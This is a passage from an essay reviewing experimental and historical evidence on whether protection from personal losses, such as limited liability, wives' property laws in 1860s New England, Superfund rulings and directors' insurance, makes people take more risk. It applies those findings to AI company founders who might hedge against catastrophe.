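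How players got rich made no detectable difference to whether they bought private protection or how much they contributed to the common solution. In some groups, players earned the rich positions by adding up numbers for five minutes. In others, the positions were assigned by lottery, and in the rest, players knew only that one of these two methods had been used. The share of players buying private protection was 46.8%, 47.1% and 47.3% respectively. This is weak evidence against the idea that self-made founders feel more entitled to look after themselves, because five minutes of arithmetic is not much like building a company.

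The study is less informative about whether protection makes people careless, because every group could buy it. Rich players bought more protection than poor players, which is unsurprising because it cost half of a rich player's money and three quarters of a poor player's. Groups in which nobody bought protection kept about 167 units, and groups with three buyers kept about 54. But players saw how much was in the group pool after each round, so some of them probably bought protection because their group was already failing.

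### Who votes to give up protection

A group might agree to ban private protection if it makes everyone worse off. In *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, Gross and Böhm (2020) let groups choose whether to ban private solutions. According to Malthouse and colleagues, groups were often willing to do so, and the bans increased support for the common solution and reduced inequality. But Gross and Böhm found that support for a ban fell as private solutions became more affordable.

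In the 2020 experiment with rich and poor players, Gross and colleagues let group members vote on whether to hand the decision to an outsider. About 51% of the poorer players voted for this, compared with 37% of the richer ones. Groups appointed an outsider only 30% of the time. The outsiders chose common solutions more often than the groups did, and would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor. If AI leaders behave like these players, those with the best hedges will be the least willing to give them up or let someone else decide.

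### Choosing a risk for someone else

In all of these games, the threat of a flood exists from the start and the worst a player can do is refuse to help, whereas an AI developer creates the danger. Other experiments are closer to the developer's situation because one player chooses how much risk another faces.

Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, gave a potential injurer 40 tokens. In each of five rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out a second player, who could do nothing to prevent it. The injurer could pay one token to cut the chance to 1%. With no liability, an accident cost the injurer nothing, as if they were perfectly hedged, so a selfish player would never pay for the reduction.

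Injurers paid for the precaution 52% of the time when they were not liable, 67% under strict liability, and 71% under a negligence rule that required the precaution. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant. Theory predicted that liability would raise the rate from 0% to 100%, but the increase was less than 20 points.

The 52% might be unusually high. Everyone chose what to do as the injurer before learning whether they would be the injurer or the victim, which may have made them more sympathetic to victims. Precaution also cost only one token out of 40. For an AI company, a delay could mean losing the market to a rival, and far fewer people might be generous with that much at stake. On the other hand, the victims here lost only a few euros, and people might take more care when a stranger's life is at risk.

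Angelova and colleagues also compared accidents that injurers could afford to compensate in full with larger ones that they couldn't. Under strict liability, injurers took precautions 69% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, which was not a significant difference. Theory also predicted no difference, because even the injurers who couldn't pay in full stood to lose at least 35 tokens, which was enough to make the precaution worth buying. The result therefore doesn't contradict Shavell's work on people who can't pay for the harm they cause, which would have to be tested with injurers who had almost nothing to lose.

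Attitudes to risk seem to have mattered at least as much as the rules. Players who afterwards described themselves as risk-loving chose safety 46% to 50% of the time under strict liability, while the other players chose it 62% to 70% of the time even with no liability.

### Restraint that wears off

*Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, 2013) tracked how such restraint changes over ten rounds. In each round, 112 students could each spend up to 50 cents to reduce the chance of losing a euro, and each cent cut that chance by two percentage points. Students who bore their own losses spent 88% of the maximum. When groups of four split every loss equally, so that each player paid only a quarter of the losses they caused, they spent 57%, although selfish players would have spent nothing.

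Players who had just caused a loss tended to spend more in the next round, even though the others had paid for most of the loss. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer interpret this as a sense of responsibility. But average spending in the sharing groups fell steadily, and the share of players who spent nothing rose from about 10% in the first round to nearly 30% in the last. Players spent less after seeing other group members' losses.

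Füllbrunn and Neugebauer compare this with Grossman's 1992 study of American savings institutions. Newly insured institutions at first took less risk than uninsured ones, and took more only after about five years. If hedges change people's behavior this slowly, an hour-long experiment will underestimate their effect. An executive who is cautious in the year after buying a bunker might take more risk five years later.

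### Protection and optimism

In *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023) tested the incentive and belief routes in an experiment with 286 participants in Berlin.

In each round, an investor could put up to €8 into an asset that would earn 75% if it succeeded. If it failed, the investor lost the whole investment in the standard version, but only a quarter of it in the capped version, where another participant lost the rest. Before choosing, investors saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds. The investment would succeed if the grid had more red dots than blue. Nobody could count the dots in time, so investors had to guess the chance of success. The grids in the two versions had the same numbers of red dots in different patterns, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to the same evidence in each version.

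With the cap, investors put in 43% of their money on average, up from 29% without it. They also rated the chance of success about 4 percentage points higher. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues estimate that this optimism accounts for about a third of the extra investment.

The total increase is modest given how much the cap changed the incentives. An investor who cares only about maximizing their own expected earnings needs a 57% chance of success to invest when bearing the full loss, but only 25% with the cap. For seven of the ten grids, the investors' average estimate of the chance of success without the cap fell between those two figures, so an investor of this kind with that estimate would have gone from investing nothing to investing everything.

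Some sessions included a cap with no victim, in which the investor bore a quarter of the loss and nobody bore the rest. The researchers also ran a version of each task in which they told investors the exact odds. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of money invested, compared with when investors bore the full loss.

| | Capped loss, nobody else harmed | Capped loss, someone else harmed |
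|---|---|---|
| Investors knew the odds | +13.6 | +11.4 |
| Investors had to guess the odds | +10.8 | +15.3 |

When investors knew the odds, they took a little less risk for the victim's sake. When they had to guess the odds, they took more risk if someone else could get hurt. They became more optimistic only when there was a victim. The researchers' explanation is that people want to think of themselves as decent, so they convince themselves that a profitable risk to someone else is small. The finding contradicted their expectations, and they call for replication.

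AI developers are like the investors who had to guess, since nobody can tell them the odds of a catastrophe. In *When Social Preferences Backfire*, Bosch-Rosa and Heinemann argue that financial regulators should set more precise and objective rules for estimating risk, which would leave less room for convenient guesses. Such rules would be much harder to write for AI because there is no long record of past disasters to estimate from.

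The result also suggests that a bunker would not make a founder more optimistic, because the cap alone had no detectable effect on beliefs. The founder's product endangers other people with or without the bunker, so even a founder without one would have a motive to believe the product is safe.

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this finding on beliefs. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019), in *Heads We Both Win, Tails Only You Lose*, showed 130 participants charts of real share prices and had some of them act as bankers who invested a client's €10. The bankers took half of any gain and none of any loss. They invested about 33 percentage points more than people investing their own money, but the two groups gave almost the same estimates of the chance of a loss.

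The two studies are more compatible than they look. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa calculated that even a true five-point shift in bankers' beliefs would produce a result at least as weak as theirs about one time in three. The later study found a shift of about four points. The 33-point effect is hard to apply to hedges, because the bankers were gambling with someone else's money as well as escaping the losses.

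### An experiment closer to the AI case

A bunker would change only the chooser's own loss, but none of these experiments changed that loss alone. In the Berlin experiment, the victim appeared only when the investor's loss was smaller. Under strict liability in Angelova and colleagues' experiment, injurers had more to lose but less reason to worry about the victim, because the victim would be compensated. This probably made the effect of personal losses look smaller than it was.

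A small change to that experiment would fix the problem. Suppose an accident always costs the victim and the person choosing the precaution €20 each, and the victim gets no compensation. The experimenters then give a random half of the choosers a shield that cuts their own loss to €2. Any difference in care between the two groups would be the effect of the hedge. Telling some choosers that the shield might not work would test whether the care they take depends on how much they trust their protection.

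Running this experiment with people who work at AI companies would answer the objection that almost all the evidence comes from students. It would still leave out the boards, investors and competitors that influence a real release, and no ethical experiment could put participants' lives at stake.

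## What happened when the law changed who pays

Legislatures and courts can change how much real business owners stand to lose, which experimenters can't do. Sometimes a new law or ruling protects some owners and leaves similar ones exposed. If the owners did nothing to get that protection, comparing the two groups is a bit like comparing the winners and losers of Oregon's Medicaid lottery, because the law protects careful and careless owners alike.

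Many legal changes are weaker evidence because they affect everyone at once. American investment banks used to be partnerships whose owners faced unlimited liability. They went public in the 1980s and seem to have taken more risk afterward. But governments were also deregulating finance in those years, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU, so it is hard to know how much the change in liability mattered.

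### Bankers and their wives' money

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies a much cleaner case, New England in the 1860s and 1870s, where the law protected part of a banker's household wealth if the bank failed. That protection makes it the closest thing to a test of a personal hedge.

Bank presidents had a lot to lose if their bank failed. They typically owned 10% to 20% of it, and shares in national banks carried double liability: a shareholder who had put in $1,000 lost that money and could owe depositors and other creditors another $1,000. Under the old common law, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property when they married, so his creditors could take that too.

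Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterward. Massachusetts passed its law in May 1855. A Boston banker who married that April risked his wife's inheritance along with his own money, while one who married in June risked only his own.

In the VoxEU article's example, a husband and wife each bring $100 to the marriage, and he invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails, he loses the $75 and owes another $75. An unprotected couple must pay the full debt and is left with $50. A protected couple pays only the $25 he still owns and keeps her $100. The law therefore covers $50 of the household's $150 loss, or a third. With a hedge of that size, the AI founder in the earlier model would accept a chance of disaster 1.5 times as high.

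In the working paper that preceded the published study, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) traced bank presidents through marriage records and the census, and had complete information for 413 of the 494 banks active in 1873. They compared presidents who lived in the same county, were about the same age and had first married at about the same age. Much of the remaining variation in who was protected came from bereavement. About 45% of the protected presidents had remarried after losing an earlier wife, compared with 11% of the unprotected ones.

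The table gives the working paper's estimates of how banks with protected presidents differed from otherwise similar banks. The crisis is the Panic of 1873 and the depression that followed.

| | Banks with protected presidents | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities as a share of capital, before the crisis | 7 to 10 points higher | 134% |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 3 to 4 points higher | 6% |
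| Mortgages, which banks were not allowed to make, as a share of 1873 loans | 2 to 3 points higher | 4% |
| Profit from 1873 to 1878, as a share of 1873 capital | 3 to 5 points lower | 26% |
| Change in deposits from 1873 to 1878 | About 13% lower | Roughly zero |

Protected presidents were also slower to admit losses. Before the crisis, both groups had about the same share of loans in arrears, but the protected presidents wrote off fewer. They tended to roll bad loans over, which let them keep paying dividends but risked a bigger loss later.

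The differences in leverage and losses were largest among presidents whose wives came from relatively rich families. This strongly supports the hedge explanation, since a law protecting wives' property does little for a man whose wife has none. Even when the wife had property, the law often made no difference. If wives owned half of the household's wealth, a failed bank's creditors could have reached the wife's share in only about 55% of cases without the law. The averages in the table include many presidents who gained no protection, so they probably understate the effect on those who did.

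Elijah Drew, one of the presidents who gained a lot, founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872, and his wife inherited $250,000 the next year. Government examiners complained year after year about low cash reserves, disguised loans that turned out to depend on land speculation in Houston, and new notes that replaced unpaid old ones. The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and recovered nothing. His wife had promised to support the bank but backed out when she saw the size of the losses. Edwin McNeil, another protected president, broke the rules by lending mostly to one local railroad, but both he and the railroad did well.

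Koudijs and colleagues checked whether something other than the law could explain the pattern. The records show no bunching of weddings just after the laws passed, as there might be if reckless men had postponed marrying to gain protection. Those men would also have had to plan for a bank they might run decades later. Riskier banks had only a small and statistically insignificant tendency to pick protected presidents. The laws might have made it easier for ambitious men from poorer families to marry into money and become bankers, but adjusting for the wealth of both families didn't change the leverage result. When the researchers followed the same banks through changes of president, the estimated increase in leverage from protection was smaller, at 4.5 points, and less certain.

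Less cautious bankers might still have been good for the economy if they funded useful projects that others considered too risky. To test this, the researchers looked at whether about 900 manufacturers used steam engines, which were expensive to install. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether protected presidents controlled that capital. The test covers only one technology and the evidence is suggestive at best, but it shows no sign that the extra risk benefited the economy.

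The study can't show whether protection changed presidents' incentives or their beliefs. A president who rolled over a bad loan might have been knowingly gambling with depositors' money, or he might have convinced himself that the borrower would repay it. He had good reason to trust his hedge because courts consistently enforced the new laws, whereas the owner of a bunker has no such track record.

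The marriage laws also differ from a bunker in that they shrank the banker's loss by leaving less for depositors to collect, while a bunker doesn't reduce anyone else's compensation. The laws therefore gave a bank president who cared about his depositors a new reason to be careful. For people with some conscience, the study may therefore understate how much their own exposure affects the risks they take.

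### Parent companies and toxic waste

People who live near a chemical plant are more like the public in the AI case than bank depositors are, because they never agreed to the risk and can't easily escape it. Depositors chose their bank and could take their money out. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied what happened to toxic emissions when American parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup bills.

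A 1980 law, usually called Superfund, makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. When a subsidiary goes bankrupt, its parent may have to pay instead. Some federal appeals courts used to hold the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The decision gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed much less where courts had already been using a narrow rule.

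Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two sets of regions. If emissions had fallen by 10% where the rule stayed much the same and by only 3% where parent companies gained protection, they would have attributed the gap to the ruling. They also compared plants with the same parent among themselves, and did the same for plants that used the same chemicals, so a struggling parent or a new safety rule for one chemical couldn't easily explain the result.

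Plants whose parent companies gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than comparison plants. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15% to 17%. Output and employment didn't detectably change, so the companies responded by taking less care rather than by changing how much they produced. By contrast, Trout expects AI developers facing far larger liabilities to cut their activity.

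The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, which is consistent with Shavell's judgment-proof argument. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. This link to executive pay helps connect the ruling to personal hedges. *Bestfoods* protected the parent company's assets, and executives' own homes and savings were not at stake in these cleanup claims. Pay seems to have been one way that the company's protection influenced executives' decisions.

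The effect is modest, but it is an average across thousands of companies, most of which probably faced little risk of a ruinous cleanup bill. Akey and Appel say they can't fully compare the social costs and benefits in their setting.

A larger number comes from weaker evidence. In a study that the Strategic Management Society summarized in 2024, Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal examined 7,400 sites owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, but the layers may not have caused the difference. Lee and Bansal also found that groups based in states with strict environmental rules tended to have their dirtiest sites further down the hierarchy, probably to make the parent harder to sue. A company that puts its most dangerous work in separate subsidiaries will show the same pattern even if the separation never changes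 how anyone runs the plants. Researchers who compared AI companies' risky projects inside separate subsidiaries with safer ones outside them could wrongly conclude that the subsidiaries caused the risk-taking.

### Bank shareholders who owed extra

Double liability offers another test, because some American states imposed it on the banks they chartered and others didn't. This test is less reliable than the one based on marriage laws, because a cautious state might both adopt double liability and supervise its banks more closely.

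The older studies mostly found that extra liability made banks safer. Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, used data from 1900 to 1915 and found that banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller share of risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them after their net worth fell. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* reports a similar pattern in Britain. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, also found less risk-taking under double liability in the United States. In Grossman's data, double-liability states had fewer bank failures in normal times but more in widespread crises, especially in 1930.

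Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, give a reason why double liability might not reduce risk-taking. Shareholders become more careful because they owe depositors extra money if the bank fails. But that money also protects depositors, who then have less reason to watch the bank, and the two effects can cancel.

They tested this by comparing New York with New Jersey in the 1920s and early 1930s. National banks had double liability in both states, but state-chartered banks had it only in New York. Before the Depression, they found no significant difference in how much cash or capital single- and double-liability banks held. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost about 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months. Anna Grodecka and Antonis Kotidis found something similar in Canada, where depositors held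 banks to account as the country phased out double liability, according to Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking, Riksbank paper finds*.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021), the largest comparison of individual banks, covers about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress than banks whose shareholders were liable for more. Distress includes closing, being taken over and having to raise emergency capital. The result held when the researchers used national banks, which had the same rules everywhere, to adjust for local conditions.

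These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Aldunate and colleagues also found that single-liability banks looked no riskier in 1928, judging by their cash and leverage. Their managers may have made worse loans, which wouldn't show up in those figures, or gambled more after the first losses. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost deposits to depositors watching more closely, while Aldunate and colleagues attribute them to the banks being in worse shape, and both could be right. The failure data seem more informative about danger than the cash ratios, but they come from one extreme crisis, and other crises gave different results.

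The 29% figure also provides a rough check on the founder model. Limited liability at most halves what a shareholder can lose in a failure, and the model predicts that a hedge of that size raises the chance of disaster by roughly 40% to 100%. The real increase was smaller, probably partly because no bank could do much to prevent the Depression and partly because the extra liability was worth less than its face value. In the 1870s, the national regulator eventually collected only 41% of what it demanded from the shareholders of failed national banks.

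AI companies have no close equivalent to depositors. Someone who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic has no deposit to withdraw and may never have used the product. Investors and large customers can leave, but they would mostly consider their own losses. If watchful depositors kept some limited-liability banks cautious, a protected AI executive would feel less of that pressure.

Aldunate and colleagues point out that bank managers and directors in this period typically held a lot of their bank's stock. This makes it hard to separate the effect of liability on owners in general from its effect on the people in charge. Mulder and Koudijs (2024), in *Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied the second effect more directly, using 241 occasions between 1919 and 1930 when a Dutch bank led the sale of new shares or bonds and promised to buy whatever investors didn't. The bank's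 executives usually had to guarantee part of each issue with their own money. The amounts they guaranteed rose in steps with the size of the issue, so they could have quite different personal stakes in two issues of nearly the same size.

When an executive personally guaranteed about 8,000 guilders more (a year's base salary for the bank's secretary), the share of the issue that investors wanted rose by about 23 percentage points. Mulder and Koudijs conclude that the executives chose better issues. But the evidence that the issuing companies were safer is weak, since they were somewhat older but not detectably less indebted, so the executives may also have worked harder to sell the issues.

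### Managers who find themselves exposed

Making people liable doesn't always lead them to prevent harm. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, looked at companies whose workers were already handling a chemical when scientists identified it as a carcinogen. The discovery meant these companies might have to pay large claims years later, as asbestos companies had. Their managers had not chosen to take on this new legal risk.

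The 2010 manuscript covers 2,209 firms and 121 chemicals. Exposed firms grew about 10% larger than unexposed ones within a few years. At least half of this growth came from buying other companies, often large, unrelated businesses that produced a lot of cash. The exposed firms paid higher premiums than other buyers, and their share prices reacted worse to the acquisition announcements. Firms already at high risk of bankruptcy grew the most.

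Buying other businesses makes a company bigger and more varied, so it is less likely to go bankrupt when the claims arrive, but it doesn't prevent cancer. Shareholders paid for this protection, and Gormley and Matsa think the managers were partly protecting themselves. Firms grew more when senior managers owned more of the firm and when shareholders had less power over them, and chief executives who expanded a lot were less likely to lose their jobs afterward.

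The study doesn't measure whether these firms also made their workplaces safer, so they may have done both. Some of the harm could no longer be prevented because workers had already been exposed. An AI developer whose model is still in testing has more chance to reduce the harm. Still, the finding suggests that a large new liability may not lead directly to more spending on safety. If diversifying is cheaper than preventing the harm, executives may diversify first.

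Another study by the same economists, *Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014), found that protection can make managers more cautious. It examined state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After a state passed one, its firms held more cash, their share prices became less volatile, and they made over a quarter more acquisitions outside their main business. The laws protected managers from being replaced by impatient investors, but not from their company failing. With investors no longer pressing them to take risks, managers ran their companies more cautiously to protect their own jobs and wealth.

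So the effect of a hedge depends on which loss it removes. A founder whom investors can't fire might use that security to delay a dangerous release, but protecting the same founder from the cost of an accident should make delay less likely. Playing it safe also meant keeping the company alive, which didn't necessarily protect outsiders. An AI company could be very cautious with its finances while releasing a system that endangers everyone else.

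### From failed banks to AI disasters

The marriage laws come closest to the financial hedges available to AI founders. A founder who sells shares and moves the money out of the company is in much the same position as a banker whose wife owns half the household's wealth. The VoxEU article gives a modern example. Dick Fuld, the last chief executive of Lehman Brothers, took out about $520 million in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the bank's collapse in 2008. Lehman's creditors couldn't reach that money. In 2009, he sold a $13.5 million house in Florida to his wife for $100. Nobody can tell from this how Fuld would have run the bank without that protected wealth, which is why the comparison of New England bankers is useful.

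Bankers also had a vivid idea of what they might lose, because banks failed often and the regulator pursued shareholders for money. No AI executive has watched a rival pay for a catastrophe. If AI executives barely think about liability, removing it won't make them much less careful. But people also learn what goes wrong from frequent failures, and an overconfident AI executive has had no such chance to learn.

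The losses in these studies also did not threaten the life of the person deciding. Drew, for example, lost his bank. The results therefore support the concern about wealth, limited liability and insurance in expensive accidents much more than the concern about shelters. They don't estimate how much risk people take when they believe they could survive a disaster that kills many others, and they are even less informative about extinction.

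A moderate effect could still matter a great deal for AI because a catastrophe could be so costly. Suppose a hedge raised the chance of catastrophe a founder would accept from 1% to 1.29%, the same 29% increase that separated the two kinds of bank. If the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the hedge would raise society's expected loss by $2.9 billion. The real figure could easily be smaller or larger, since the hedge might cover much less or much more of the founder's loss than limited liability covered for a bank shareholder.

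Finally, New England bank presidents had unusual control. Their boards met sporadically and left most decisions to them, and one examiner wrote of a president that "his word is law". When a president became less careful, little inside the bank could stop him. The same change in a chief executive should matter less in an AI company with an active board and safety team. The old banks may be a fairly good guide to AI companies where a founder holds most of the votes.

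## Studies of executives and of insured households

The New England marriage laws protected bankers whether or not they were careful, but most people with protection chose it. The reasons executives sell their shares and homeowners buy insurance may also affect how much risk they take.

Economists call it adverse selection when people buy insurance because they expect accidents. In simple data, this looks exactly like moral hazard, where people take more risk because they are insured. Advantageous selection, where more cautious people are more likely to buy insurance, can hide moral hazard.

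Both kinds of selection seem to occur in directors' and officers' insurance, which companies usually buy to cover claims against their executives and board members personally. In *What drives corporate insurance demand?*, Park (2018) found that Korean companies bought more cover after a change in the law on shareholder class actions made lawsuits more likely, even though the price of cover was rising. But Lu, Boyer and Kleffner (2023), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Directors' and Officers' Liability Risk*, found that firms with better records on social responsibility were more likely to buy the cover and paid less for it. A company with a large policy might therefore be expecting lawsuits or be unusually well run.

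### Bank chiefs in 2008

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found from the filings of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers that the investment banks' executives had already taken out a great deal of money before the banks collapsed in 2008. This weakens some commentators' argument that pay couldn't have encouraged the two chief executives to gamble, since each man's shares lost over $900 million from their peak value and nobody would knowingly risk that much.

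| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings in the bank at the start | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |

The executive teams at both banks made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their stock throughout lost most of their investment. Neither bank made its executives repay any bonuses.

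Lehman's Dick Fuld sold about 12.4 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still had about 10.9 million in 2008, so he had sold a little over half of the shares he could otherwise have lost. In the founder model, a hedge of that size roughly doubles the chance of disaster the founder accepts. But that result assumes the founder sees the danger, and Bebchuk and colleagues grant that the executives would have sold everything if they had expected the collapse. They argue only that the executives had a reason to take too much risk and may have acted on it.

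Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, a study of 95 banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. Over the next two years, chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Most reported selling no shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that let executives keep their shares while passing the risk to someone else, and found none.

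Banks whose chief executives had the biggest stakes did worse during the crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stake went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower. We would expect the opposite if having a lot to lose had made these chiefs careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks that looked good for shareholders and turned out badly.

This result fits poorly with the idea that personal exposure produces caution, but a shareholding is an unusual kind of exposure because chiefs with more to lose also have more to gain. The researchers measured each stake by how much the chief would gain if the share price rose 1%. Shareholders in an indebted bank can profit from gambles because creditors bear part of the losses, so a chief who thinks like a shareholder may want more risk. The chiefs who kept the most shares may also have been the most confident, which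 could explain some of their risk-taking. For similar reasons, a founder with a fortune in AI company stock isn't simply the opposite of a founder with a bunker.

Bhagat and Bolton (2014), in *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation*, studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions and mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues. An excerpt from their work in *What Did Bank CEOs Know And When Did They Know It?* (2011), on the blog The Baseline Scenario, reports that bank CEOs were 30 times more likely to sell their own bank's stock than to buy it on the open market. People who receive much of their pay in shares will sell far more often than they buy, whatever they think of the price, so the blog's interpretation that the CEOs thought the stock was overvalued seems too strong.

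Neither side measured how much of each chief's total wealth would survive the bank's failure, which is the figure that matters most for a financial hedge. Both sides agree that the chiefs didn't see the crash coming. If they're right, bigger penalties alone might not have made the chiefs much more careful.

### Insurance for directors and officers

Canada requires listed companies to disclose their directors' and officers' insurance, so it is a useful place to study whether legal hedges change what executives do. *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and acquisition outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou) examined 709 takeovers by 278 Canadian companies between 2002 and 2008. About 72% of the buyers had this insurance, with an average personal limit of C$46.5 million. That limit is large compared with what most executives own, though modest for a big company.

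Around the announcement of a takeover, uninsured buyers' share prices rose 1.42% more than the market's movements would predict, while insured buyers' rose only 0.32% more. Insured buyers also paid more, offering an average of 47.6% above the target's share price four weeks earlier, compared with 22.9% for uninsured buyers. The researchers could calculate this premium for only about 160 deals.

Worse managers might buy more insurance, so Lin and colleagues adjusted for the company's past growth and who owned its shares. The pattern remained. They then used only the part of a company's cover predicted by how much others in its industry bought, assuming that industry habits affect takeovers only through the insurance. The result held again, but this test isn't conclusive, because takeovers may also tend to go badly in industries where companies buy more cover. Lin and colleagues also suggest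 that uninsured directors may be too timid and turn down some good deals.

A related study, *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and loan spreads*, by Lin, Officer and colleagues, looked at 615 bank loans to 186 Canadian firms. Lenders charged higher interest to firms with more cover. A one-standard-deviation increase in cover added about 0.19 percentage points to an interest margin that averaged 1.82 points. Firms with more cover also had more volatile share prices and had to correct their accounts more often. The extra interest was smaller for firms with a large shareholder, more analysts following them, or a lender that knew them well, so outside scrutiny may limit what an insured executive can do.

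Here the researchers followed firms as their cover changed and also used a legal reform that had widened directors' liability, and both checks supported the main result. Boyer and Tennyson (2015), in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance, Corporate Risk and Risk Taking*, tried to correct for selection in a different Canadian dataset and also concluded that cover leads to more risk-taking, even though insurers charge riskier firms more.

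More risk-taking could benefit shareholders if managers had been too cautious. The loan study found moderate evidence that cover made large investments more valuable at well-supervised firms. But Chen, Li and Zou (2016), in *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and the cost of equity*, found that share prices fell when companies increased their cover, and that cash flow didn't improve afterward.

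Results from Asia point the other way. *Directors and officers liability insurance and the wealth effect of M&A announcements* (Nguyen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 278 takeovers by Taiwanese companies, in which heavily insured buyers did better for their shareholders. *The effect of directors' and officers' liability insurance on tunneling* (2026) covers Chinese listed companies from 2003 to 2020. Tunneling, in which insiders siphon off a company's assets, grew more slowly where managers had cover. Insurers may be supervising their customers in these markets, or better-run companies may be more likely to buy cover. Lawsuits may also be a weaker threat there, in which case insurance removes less deterrence.

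The Canadian evidence makes it fairly likely that legal cover makes executives somewhat less careful, at least where shareholders often sue. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the marriage laws, because each company chose how much cover to buy.

### Pay that executives can lose

Some executive pay works as the opposite of a hedge. Many companies owe their executives pensions and deferred salary, which economists call inside debt. If the company goes bankrupt, the executives usually have to wait with its other unsecured creditors and may lose most of the money. Several prominent chief executives lost large amounts this way in the financial crisis, according to *CEO Inside Debt Holdings and the Riskiness of Firm Investment and Financial Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011).

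Earlier studies had found that executives take less risk when they have more inside debt, which is pay the company owes them later. In *Executive Compensation Structure and Credit Spreads*, Colonnello, Curatola and Hoang (2014) examined whether it matters that executives can lose this pay if the company goes bankrupt. Some companies put deferred pay in a trust that survives bankruptcy, so their executives are owed similar pay but have much less to lose. The study covered American firms between 2006 and 2011 and used the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a company fails to repay its debts. These cost more when investors think default is more likely.

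Inside debt was associated with cheaper swaps only when it was large and the executive stood to lose it in a bankruptcy. The hedge theory predicts this pattern, which is more informative than a comparison of high and low pay. But executives at shaky companies have good reason to demand a trust to protect it. The researchers tried to address this problem by using differences in income tax between the states where people retire, which affect how much pay executives want to defer. Swap prices reflect what investors expected, so they are indirect evidence of what the executives did.

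### Executives' own savings

Norway taxes wealth, so researchers can use its tax records to see what chief executives own outside their companies. Boustanifar and Zhang (2016), in *CEOs' Personal Portfolio and Corporate Policies*, used these records to study almost 26,000 CEO-firm pairs. Most of the firms were small private businesses, with an average of about 14 employees.

Chief executives who borrowed heavily in their private lives tended to run heavily indebted companies. The link probably reflects personality and which executives companies choose to hire, because changes in an executive's personal borrowing were not matched by changes in the company's.

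By contrast, when chief executives moved more of their outside wealth into shares, bonds and funds, their companies borrowed less, held more cash and spent less on research and development the following year. The link was stronger when the chief executive owned much of the company or also chaired the board. Boustanifar and Zhang think chief executives with riskier outside investments were making their companies safer to compensate.

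By the same reasoning, a chief executive who moves personal savings somewhere safe will let the company take more risk, which is close to the worry about AI founders who cash out. The study also reports that Faccio, Marchica and Mura found riskier investment in firms whose controlling shareholders had spread their wealth widely. But cause and effect could be reversed in the Norwegian data. A chief executive who knows the company is about to have a quiet year might feel free to put more money in the stock market.

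### Chiefs who grew up near a disaster

Executives can also feel protected because they have survived danger before. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) studied 1,508 American-born chief executives of large listed companies. They recorded the earthquakes, hurricanes, floods and other natural disasters that struck each executive's birth county when the executive was between 5 and 15, and the share of the county's population that died.

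Chief executives who grew up in counties with a moderate death toll from disasters ran companies with debt ratios 3.4% higher than those of executives who had seen no fatal disaster. Their companies also held less cash, made more acquisitions and went bankrupt more often. Executives from counties with an extreme death toll ran companies with debt ratios 3.7% lower. *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) suggests that children gain confidence in handling risk from milder disasters but learn from extreme ones how badly things can go.

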